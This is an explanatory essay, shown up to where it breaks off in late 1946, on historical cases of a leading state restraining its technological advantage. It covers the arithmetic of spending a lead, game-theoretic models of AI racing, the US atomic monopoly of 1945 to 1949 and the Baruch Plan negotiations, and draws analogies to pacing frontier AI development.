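# Historical cases of a leading state restraining its own technological advantage

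## What it means for a leader to hold back

A state that leads its rivals in a military technology can choose not to use its full advantage. It may leave a weapon unbuilt, build it but keep it in storage, stop testing it, or offer to give it up if others do the same. The United States has faced this choice several times since 1945, including over nuclear, biological and space weapons.

Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned for the American hydrogen bomb, also planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States never built it. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on technology governance, lists the case alongside weather weapons, radioactive "death dust" and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate how often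 governments drop a technology because weapons that nobody built get little attention.

The question has returned with artificial intelligence, because the heads of several leading American AI companies now want to slow its development while the United States is still ahead of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Several published safety plans depend on an American lead to provide that time.

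### Leads, and how a state spends one

A *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. *Spending a lead* means slowing or stopping one's own progress while still ahead, and using the time for something else, such as safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the same idea in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, as "cashing in" part of a lead during the most dangerous stretch of AI development. He thought a two-month lead would leave a country no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would give it room to manoeuvre.

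The sums are simple as long as the rival keeps a steady pace. Take a leader 12 months ahead, and suppose that both sides normally make one month of progress per month. If the leader stops for 9 months, the rival closes 9 months of the gap and the leader restarts with 3. Half speed for 18 months costs the same, since the leader moves forward by 9 months while the rival moves forward by 18. In general:

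lead spent = (1 − *s*) × *T*

Here *s* is the leader's speed as a fraction of its normal pace, and *T* is the number of months it stays at that speed. Before the rival catches up, a leader 12 months ahead can stop for 12 months, run at half speed for 24 months, or run at nine-tenths speed for ten years.

Stopping for 9 months and then running at full speed for another 9 brings the leader to the same point as 18 months at half speed, but the dangers along the way differ. If the leader starts 12 months ahead, stopping leaves it only 3 months ahead after nine months, while going at half speed leaves it 7.5 months ahead, with time to change its mind. This matters because nobody knows the exact size of a lead. A government that believes it has 12 months, really has 8, and stops for 9 will restart a month behind. But a leader that stops also spends those nine months with a less advanced, and presumably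 less dangerous, technology. A government therefore has reason to slow down gradually if it mostly fears its rival, and to stop at once if it mostly fears the technology.

A lead also shrinks or grows with the rival's effort. If the rival doubles its pace, a 12-month lead becomes a 6-month lead, even if the leader changes nothing. Conversely, a leader with more resources than its rival can regain the lead it has given up. Avi Parrack, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), estimates that one leading American AI company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, which Parrack offers as preliminary, the leader would gain 0.9 months of lead each month and recover a nine-month sacrifice in ten months. Parrack therefore puts more weight on the American advantage in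 computing power, which he counts in years, than on a research lead of a few months.

### When the rival copies

The assumption that a rival advances at a steady pace is weakest when the rival makes part of its progress by copying the leader. It can read what the leader publishes, hire the leader's people or steal designs. In AI, it can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation.

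Depending on how the rival copies, a pause can shrink the leader's lead much more than it would without copying, or hardly at all. The table starts from the same 12-month gap and shows the leader's position nine months later, in months of progress.

| How the rival advances | Leader kept going at full speed | Leader stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By its own work alone, at the normal pace | 12 ahead | 3 ahead |
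| By its own work, plus half a month copied every month | 7.5 ahead | 1 behind |
| By stealing everything on the first day, then working at the normal pace | level | 9 behind |
| By copying alone, always a year late | 12 ahead | 3 ahead, and 12 again a year after restarting |

The rival in the second row catches up after eight months. With nothing left to copy, it then advances on its own and is one month ahead when the leader restarts. Theft is worse, and it destroys the lead whether or not the leader pauses. Parrack calls the American lead in AI "functionally illusory" as long as China or another state can steal most of it overnight, and lists time to secure the laboratories as one benefit of a slowdown.

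A rival that can only copy, by contrast, reaches the leader's old position in month 12 and then stalls for nine months, because the leader made no progress during its pause for the rival to copy. By then the leader is moving again. Such a rival's progress depends on the leader's, so a pause does not permanently shrink the lead. Real rivals both copy and make advances of their own. A government that wants to know how much of its lead a pause will give up therefore has to find out how much of its rival's progress is independent, which is hard to learn about a secret programme.

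### What a state can hold back from

*Restraint* is a decision not to use, deploy, test or develop a technology that the state could have pursued. A state that drops a weapon because it would never have worked has not shown restraint. Maas warns that the two cases are easy to confuse afterwards, because people tend to assume that an abandoned weapon was never workable, even when the government gave it up over risk, cost or moral doubt.

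*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) counts an arms control measure as a success if it limits what states do at any stage, from research through development, production and fielding to use. How much the leader gives up depends heavily on the stage. A promise not to *use* a weapon leaves the lead intact, since the laboratories can carry on as before. A leader that holds back from *deployment*, or putting the weapon into service, loses some readiness and practical experience, but its designers can still improve the weapon. A halt to *testing* is more restrictive because engineers can go on drawing up new designs but grow less sure that they would work. Only a halt to *development* stops the leader's progress, and it is the closest historical counterpart to what people now propose for AI.

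A state can give away its lead without slowing down, by publishing what it knows or sharing it with a rival. Secrecy protects the lead but makes restraint harder to prove, because a rival that cannot see inside the leader's laboratories cannot tell whether work there has paused or secretly sped up.

Restraint can also be *unilateral*, which does not depend on a rival doing the same, or *reciprocal*, which lasts only while the rival holds back too. Reciprocal restraint may rest on a treaty, but Lamberth and Scharre point to many successful arrangements that had no legal force, and to some that the parties never put into words. It usually needs *verification*, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping to the limit. A leader may also merely *offer* restraint. Its programme then continues as before until the rival accepts, so a refused offer does not reduce its lead. Historians can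 disagree for a long time about whether such an offer was sincere or drafted in the expectation of a refusal.

### Why rivals arm when both would rather not

Two states can both prefer a world with fewer weapons and still both build them. Each would be content to hold back if the other did. But a state that holds back alone ends up worse off than if both had built, so if neither can be sure the other will hold back, both build.

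In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when a leader holds back. Their model has two AI firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a fixed rate *g*, more slowly than a racing firm. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can make safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate *α*, and fall with its rival's, at rate *β*.

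The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. The danger is so small that both do better by racing.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a race between the two breaks down, because the firm in front gains by easing off for a while even if its rival does not.
- Between the two values, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves. Both firms would prefer pacing, yet a firm whose rival always races does best to race as well.

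The trap lies in the middle band, whose width is (1 − *g*)*β*. The band widens with the harm that each side suffers from the other's progress, and it would vanish if neither suffered any.

One of their numerical examples shows how close the leader's choice can be. A firm slightly ahead earns 0.345 per unit of its starting profits if it races at once. It earns 0.340 if it slows down until the rival draws level and the rival keeps racing. The same formulas give about 0.370 if the rival also slows down once it has caught up. The better choice therefore depends on what the leader expects the rival to do at that point. In this example, a chance of about one in six that the rival will also slow down is enough to make slowing down worthwhile, although a larger lead or a smaller danger would change that threshold.

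In Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing is harder to sustain when firms can conceal new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The model fits weapons less closely in another respect, because its disasters strike both sides, whoever caused them, while most weapons threaten mainly the enemy. A state that builds such weapons therefore has less reason of its own to slow down.

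People do not always behave as such models predict, so experiments are a useful check. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They tended to copy the opponent's last choice, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Both tendencies give a leader some reason to hold back, since a follower may respond with restraint of its own and feels less pressure as the gap closes. But a leader that gives up most of its lead is close to falling behind, where it may be more likely to choose unsafe development itself. It is unknown how far these findings apply to governments.

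Lamberth and Scharre call arms control the exception when nations compete, and the logic above explains why. But the Washington think tank CNAS (2022) notes that states have sought mutual restraint and left certain weapons unused even at the height of total war.

### Six questions to ask of each case

A leading state that holds back can give up much more or much less than it appears to. Six questions help to establish how much it gave up.

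1. **How large was the lead?** The leader's own estimate at the time matters as much as the true figure, because the government acted on the estimate.
2. **What did the leader give up?** It may have been use, deployment, testing, development or exclusive knowledge. A promise not to do something that nobody had planned to do is worth little.
3. **Did it have a substitute?** A *substitute* is another weapon that does the same military job, so that giving up the first costs little. Ordinary hydrogen bombs, which could already destroy any city, were a substitute for Teller's ten-gigaton design.
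4. **What hedge did it keep?** A *hedge* is the research, facilities or stocks that a state keeps so that it can restart a restrained programme. A hedge makes restraint easier to accept at home. Abroad it can look like preparation for cheating.
5. **What did the rival do?** It may have held back too, carried on as before or sped up. It may also have agreed to a limit and then attempted a *breakout*, a quick return to the restrained activity, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage.
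6. **How long did the restraint last?** What ended it matters too. If a leader resumes as soon as its rival catches up, it was probably holding back only because it could afford to.

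## 1945 to 1949: the United States alone has the atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. It remained the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Historians call those four years the atomic monopoly. After Nagasaki the United States did not use the bomb in war again, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep the monopoly. But it kept building and improving bombs, so it held back from using its advantage without slowing the development of the technology.

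### Bombs, bombers and crews

The American stockpile was much smaller than the public knew. The table compares the official figures, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, with a higher series. The higher figures appear in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and in a standard statistical reference work (Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*).

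| Year | Bombs built (official) | Bombs in stock (official) | Total yield in megatons (official) | Bombs in stock (higher series) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The higher figures for 1947 and 1948 are more than double the official ones, so arguments that depend on the exact number of bombs in those years are unreliable. Both series show a very small stockpile until 1947 and fast growth afterwards.

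In a memo titled *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb programme (the Manhattan Project), forecast three bombs in August and more each month after that. The factories made only seven in all of 1946. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), Groves was struggling to hold the production system together after the war, and technical problems threatened to close part of the plutonium plant. Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, and someone in the room remembered him looking "grim and gray". Planners thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but the armed forces had only a handful and no teams to assemble them.

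Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Until mid-1948, only some 30 to 35 aircraft could carry one. All belonged to a single group based in New Mexico, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. According to Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare two per day, so preparing the official 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Over 303 runs, the typical miss was 10,100 feet, or nearly two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy its target.

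Only a few officials knew these numbers. FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

### Guessing when the monopoly would end

The value of the monopoly also depended on how long it would last, and nearly everyone expected it to last longer than it did. The forecasts below come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

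| Who | When | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | in perhaps six years, so about 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | in 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | in five years, so about 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| CIA | December 1947 | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
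| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948, repeated 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| *Actual test* | | *29 August 1949* |

The CIA issued its last forecast five days before the first Soviet atomic test. Its estimates had become less accurate as analysts studied the question, because they narrowed their range towards later dates.

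The analysts' biggest mistake was about the Soviet Union's supply of uranium. A trust that Groves ran had bought up 97% of the world's known supply, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. The analysts trusted the surveys even when better evidence arrived. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much calcium of such purity was in extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets might be making as much as 60 tons of the metal a month. The CIA concluded that they could not have the ore for this, but they had found usable deposits in the Urals.

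The analysts also based their estimates on how long the American project had taken. They did not account for what Soviet spies had learned from that project, the help of captured German scientists or the knowledge that a bomb would work. Gordin adds that Groves was right about the weakness of the Soviet economy but did not allow for Stalin's power to take factories from occupied countries and divert resources from civilian needs to one project. Gordin also noticed that "five years" was a popular estimate in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date of a Soviet bomb kept moving later.

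As a result, the United States badly overestimated its lead. In July 1948 the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb was five years away, but the American monopoly lasted only 14 more months.

### Held back, and not held back

Truman first restrained the use of the atomic bomb on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when he ordered that no more be dropped without his express approval. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Truman had believed that Hiroshima was a military base, learned otherwise two days after the attack, and had no warning that a second bomb would follow so soon. He told his cabinet that he could not stand the thought of killing "all those kids". Japan surrendered within days.

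Truman never told Stalin to give something up or face atomic attack, even when the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western half of Berlin in June 1948. The United States flew in food and coal instead. It also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, which many people took as a hint that it might use atomic bombs, although those aircraft could not carry them. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* accepts that Truman hoped the monopoly would give him some leverage, but calls it an overstatement to say that he bombed Japan mainly to impress Moscow.

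Meanwhile, the United States continued its weapons work. In mid-1946 it exploded bombs among ships at Bikini Atoll to see what the ships could withstand. In the spring of 1948 it tested new designs in three more explosions, called Operation Sandstone, one of which released nearly twice the energy of the first bomb in 1945. The new designs also allowed a larger stockpile, and production rose from 4 bombs in 1947 to 123 in 1949. Truman told his officials that he disliked the whole business, but that "until we are sure about peace, there's nothing else to do".

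By the summer of 1946, US military planners expected any war with the Soviet Union to open with an Allied retreat from the European mainland and an air offensive, probably atomic, against Soviet industry. They expected years of mobilisation and a ground campaign to follow.

### The case for striking first

A preventive war is one that a state starts because the balance of power favours it now and will later favour its enemy. The atomic monopoly seemed to give the United States exactly this reason to fight the Soviet Union. If war was coming anyway, it was better to fight while only one side had the bomb.

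The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known public argument of this sort. He wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted a world government, and he was prepared for war if the threat failed. He aimed to prevent a later war in which both sides would have nuclear weapons. Russell later denied for a time that he had held this view, but Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that he did publicly support a form of preventive war between 1945 and 1948.

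In his book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), George Quester tries to explain why the United States did not do what Russell wanted. Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, lists others whom Quester counts as advocates, including Winston Churchill, Groves, LeMay, Szilard and the mathematician John von Neumann. Quester thought that few people argued for it openly, but the idea was more common in private. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), found preventive war thinking surprisingly widespread among American officials, who expected their country's advantage to shrink whether or not they used it. Gentile, writing on post-war military planning, explains why such thinking can be hard to spot in the documents. Americans held strongly to the ideal of never striking first, so officers who favoured preventive war tended to say so cryptically.

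Even someone who accepted the logic had good reasons to object. George Kennan, the diplomat who shaped much of American policy towards Moscow, thought Stalin far less reckless than Hitler. If he was right, the war that the advocates wanted to fight early might never come. Quester doubted that a victory would have settled the nuclear problem for good. Other countries could still have built bombs later, and the United States would have had to choose between policing all of them and accepting the risk it had just fought a war to remove.

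### Who should hold the bombs

In 1947 Truman placed the entire stockpile with the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body. The armed forces wanted it back, and at a meeting on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Berlin blockade, Defence Secretary James Forrestal formally asked for it. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein 2025), a history of Truman and the bomb, gives a full account of the meeting. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that soldiers needed to handle the weapon before they had to use it. He added that military custody would let commanders spread the bombs among several bases and help designers improve them. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that his staff had the expertise and that civilian control was in any case a matter of principle.

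Truman sided with Lilienthal. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon", he told the officers and officials, because it was used to kill women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that 98% of the atomic budget went on weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that the request had failed.

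Those lines come from the diary of Lilienthal, who had just won the argument. Forrestal's note, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), is much drier. It records Truman's remark that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it, but doesn't mention the women and children. The two accounts agree on the main point, that Truman wanted to make the decision himself. The evidence for his moral feeling depends more on Lilienthal's account, although Lilienthal recorded similar remarks from Truman on other occasions that year.

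Although Truman kept the bombs from the military, he did not rule out using them. In September 1948 he tacitly approved NSC-30, a policy paper that required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons and left the decision to the president alone. NSC-30 argued that any hint of American reluctance might invite a Soviet attack. At about the same time, Truman said he prayed he would never have to give the order, but would give it if necessary.

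Civilians had full custody of the atomic weapons until the Korean War, when Truman transferred a small number to the military. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026), Wellerstein interprets the transfer as part of an unspoken bargain, since Truman wanted military leaders to support his dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea.

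### Why the United States did not press its advantage

The simplest explanation for American restraint is the shortage of bombs. According to the historian David Holloway, as late as May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The shortage largely explains why there was no war in 1946 or 1947. It explains the absence of an ultimatum less well, because a threat depends on what the other side fears, and Stalin was afraid. Avey quotes him as saying after the Soviet test in 1949 that, had it been delayed another year or so, the bomb might have been "tested" on the Soviet Union.

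But Stalin had his own threat in the Red Army. In early 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten divisions against any attack in Europe. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home. American intelligence thought these forces could overrun the whole continent in about six months, and some analysts said two. A preventive war would therefore have begun with the loss of the countries the United States most wanted to protect. An ultimatum would have carried the same risk if Stalin had rejected it.

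Voters were another constraint. *Collections* (2022), from the history blog ACOUP, points out that the British, French and American publics did not want a third world war so soon after the second. Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, also names moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason for American restraint. This may not be independent support, because the study's author, whose name the Pentagon blacked out, was at the University of Maryland, where Quester taught. Americans also seem to have objected more to starting a war than to killing civilians in one, since there was little public protest when American bombers burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945.

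Wellerstein puts more weight on Truman himself. He argues that Truman's horror at what happened in Japan led him to keep the bomb away from the military and refuse to treat it as an ordinary weapon, which helped to establish the custom of not using it. Diaries from the time make this persuasive on custody of the bomb, but it is harder to reconcile with everything else Truman approved. John Lauder, a former CIA officer who reviewed the book favourably, notes that Truman also started the great expansion of the arsenal (Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*).

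Finally, overconfidence may have made the question seem less urgent, since a president who expected to keep the monopoly until 1953 would have had little reason to risk a war in 1948.

The years after the Soviet test help test these explanations, because several of the conditions changed. The overconfidence ended immediately. The shortage of bombs eased as the stockpile grew from 299 in 1950 to 1,703 in 1954. Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. If any one of these conditions had been holding the United States back, an attack should have become more likely once it changed.

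Discussion of preventive war continued after 1949. Trachtenberg's article covers it from 1949 to 1954, and Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) follows it to 1955. In April 1950, NSC-68, the policy paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War, rejected preventive war on the grounds that an atomic attack probably would not make the Soviet leadership surrender and that many Americans would probably find a first strike repugnant. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech at once. Eisenhower's government also rejected preventive war in its basic security policy at the end of 1954.

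The shortage of bombs, the false forecasts and Truman's character cannot fully explain the restraint, because it outlasted all three. The Red Army and the reluctance to start a war were constraints throughout. The later period is an imperfect comparison, because by then the Soviet Union also had bombs with which to retaliate, which was a new reason for caution. Still, those two constraints probably did most to avert a preventive war, while Truman's own feelings best explain the fight over custody.

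### An unused lead is not a spent one

A state declines to exploit a lead when it does not use that lead to gain something from its rival by force or threats. It can do this without slowing its own work.

The United States did not slow its bomb program between 1945 and 1949, so it gave up none of its lead. Production was slow in the first two years, but this was not restraint, because Groves was trying to speed it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the first American test. By then, the United States had well over a hundred bombs and better designs.

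Truman restrained the use of atomic weapons and, to a lesser degree, their deployment, since civilian custody made the forces somewhat less ready. Both restraints were unilateral and easy to reverse. Truman could release the weapons to the military whenever he chose, and the stockpile grew every year.

The restraint did not slow the Soviet programme. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort as soon as the war ended, and he had no reason to rely on an American president's private feelings for his country's safety, since he could not observe them and the next president might not share them. But he was cautious during the Berlin blockade. His forces left the airlift largely alone, and in 1949 he accepted defeat rather than escalate. Avey attributes part of that caution to the American bomb, but admits there is little direct evidence of what Stalin was thinking during the crisis.

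The equivalent for a government ahead in AI would be to keep training more powerful systems without coercing its rivals. That could well prevent a war, but it would not give safety researchers more time. Truman's government made one proposal that would eventually have required the United States to stop making bombs, the 1946 offer of international control, but it kept making them during the negotiations.

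## 1946: the Baruch Plan to place atomic energy under international control

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled the world's uranium and every plant that could make bomb material. The Soviet Union proposed destroying the bombs first and arranging the checks afterwards. The two governments argued about the order into 1948, while both kept working on their own weapons.

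The idea of international control dates from the war. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to start talks with Moscow before an arms race began. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposals from there to 1946. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, made the first proposal with detailed stages, under which the United States would give up its bombs last. That same month Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada publicly committed to international control. In December Stalin agreed that a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission should study how to achieve it.

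### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

The American government now needed a policy, so Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, was running a public power agency, the Tennessee Valley Authority, and then had no connection with atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied most of the physics, and the other three were company executives. After about seven weeks they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

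The consultants first considered and unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, in which every country promises not to build bombs and inspectors check. Peaceful atomic energy and bombs need the same ore and much the same plants, so inspectors would often have to judge what a country intended to do with them. Guarding a single uranium-enrichment plant against theft by its own government would take about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where the country's scientists worked.

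Able scientists would not want to be inspectors, and those who took the job would fall behind the people they were watching. An inspector can't search sensibly for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. Worst of all, a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

### An authority that owned the mines

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority, attached to the United Nations, would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and only it would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as medical uses, small research reactors and some power stations.

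A national uranium mine would then be illegal whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. Other countries could treat the mine itself as a warning, without having to prove a hostile purpose. The scheme relied on the fact that nobody knew how to start a chain reaction without uranium. It also addressed the problem of inspectors who knew too little, since the Authority's staff would run the most advanced plants in the world and hear of new methods first.

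Barnard and colleagues recognized that a government might one day seize the plants on its soil. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could do the same. By a later American estimate, a country that seized a plant might need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would therefore have replaced an American lead of several years with a situation in which several powers were about a year from a bomb and each could see the others start.

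The Authority was to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope to spoil it for bombs, but hopes for this safeguard soon faded. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could remove the isotope, but thought that turning one reactor's fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years. Critics doubted this at once. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Department of State, 1946) describes how Groves gathered a group of Manhattan Project scientists to examine the safeguard. The next day's *New York Times* reported that denaturing was no sure protection.

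International control would have ended the American monopoly sooner, but the report's last part, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, assumed that the monopoly would fade within five to twenty years anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the facts needed to begin negotiations might save a well-equipped rival up to one year out of five. The disclosure would probably have helped the Soviets less than that, because their spies had already sent home much of the same information.

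In its covering letter, the committee also pointed out that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when talks began, or even when the Authority opened, and could leave that decision for later. If the scheme broke down halfway, American plants would still be on American soil. Groves, still confident of a long monopoly, signed the letter with Acheson and Bush.

### Baruch's terms

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and obtained the power to change the policy. He spoke to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and most of its powers but left more of the mining to private companies and conceded that the public had overrated denaturing.

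Baruch's main addition to the Acheson-Lilienthal report was punishment. The report's consultants had wanted to give other countries a clear warning and time to act on it. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The UN Charter let each of the five great powers veto action by the Security Council, but Baruch insisted that no country should have a veto over atomic violations. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) singles out automatic punishment as the point on which he went beyond the report.

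Baruch also said that once a system of control was in "effective operation", with penalties in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full technical knowledge. He gave no dates and left the stages, or at least the way of moving from one to the next, to be set in the Authority's charter. But an early task would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, which meant sending foreign geologists into the Soviet Union.

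### Gromyko's reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented his own draft treaty, which the UN library lists as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko 1946). Countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy their existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that countries kept to the agreement, and the Council's permanent members would keep their veto.

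Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied with a list of earlier bans that had failed. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from that July, the list included the bans on poisoned wells and dum-dum bullets, and the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, whose signatories had gone on researching both. At the end of the month, Gromyko said critics had misread him, since the Security Council could impose sanctions too. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he also said no inspection could guarantee peace. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had taken a similar view of inspection, but it proposed a much more intrusive remedy.

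### Who would go first

Both the American and Soviet plans would have left no country owning atomic bombs. They differed in what each side would have to give up before it got anything in return.

| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The Authority surveys uranium, including Soviet deposits | Countries ban making and using atomic weapons |
| Middle | The Authority takes over mines and plants | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
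| End | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | Committees arrange exchanges of information and check compliance |
| If it fails halfway | The United States has its bombs and knows where Soviet mines and plants are | The United States has no bombs and cannot see what the Soviet Union is building |

In a July 1946 letter to Truman, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace explained why the Baruch Plan was difficult for the Soviet Union to accept. He wrote that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium and thorium the country had. The plan asked Moscow to reveal both while the United States kept its bombs, bombers and bases and decided whether to continue. *Pravda* similarly asked why the Americans should be free to make bombs for most of the process.

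The Soviet Union also could not take back any information it disclosed. If the plan collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have a map of Soviet mines and plants. American planners were then struggling to find targets in the Soviet Union, so a list of atomic sites would have been useful to anyone who wanted a preventive war. Fear of such a war had some basis, since in 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic plants to American bombs.

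Gromyko's proposed sequence put the United States at risk instead. It would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise, while the Soviet Union could have secretly continued any work it had started. The American sacrifice would have been smaller than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs at the end of 1946, and Gromyko's treaty would have let it keep its plants, which could have replaced the bombs in little more than a year even at the poor production rate of 1946. But Truman himself did not yet know how small the stockpile was, so American officials could not judge how much they would be giving up.

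Smaller steps, taken in turn, would not have solved the problem of inspection. Any checks thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened the Soviet Union to foreigners on a scale that Stalin regarded as dangerous in itself, and any checks he could tolerate would have left room for a hidden programme.

### From the first talks to deadlock

Weapons programmes continued during the negotiations. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini on 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, and another later that month. On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the American Atomic Energy Commission and ended nearly all sharing of atomic information with other countries, even Britain. None of this broke the terms of the American offer, which committed the United States to nothing until controls were working, but it can't have helped persuade the Soviet government to accept.

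Baruch had little room to bargain, because two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve any treaty. His team discussed the plan's stages with military representatives on 22 August. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) records that Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, the leading senators on foreign policy, were emphatic about proceeding step by step.

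The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces what followed through Stalin's cables. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. But by 9 November Stalin had approved Molotov's suggestion that the Soviet proposals include permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, where Moscow had a veto.

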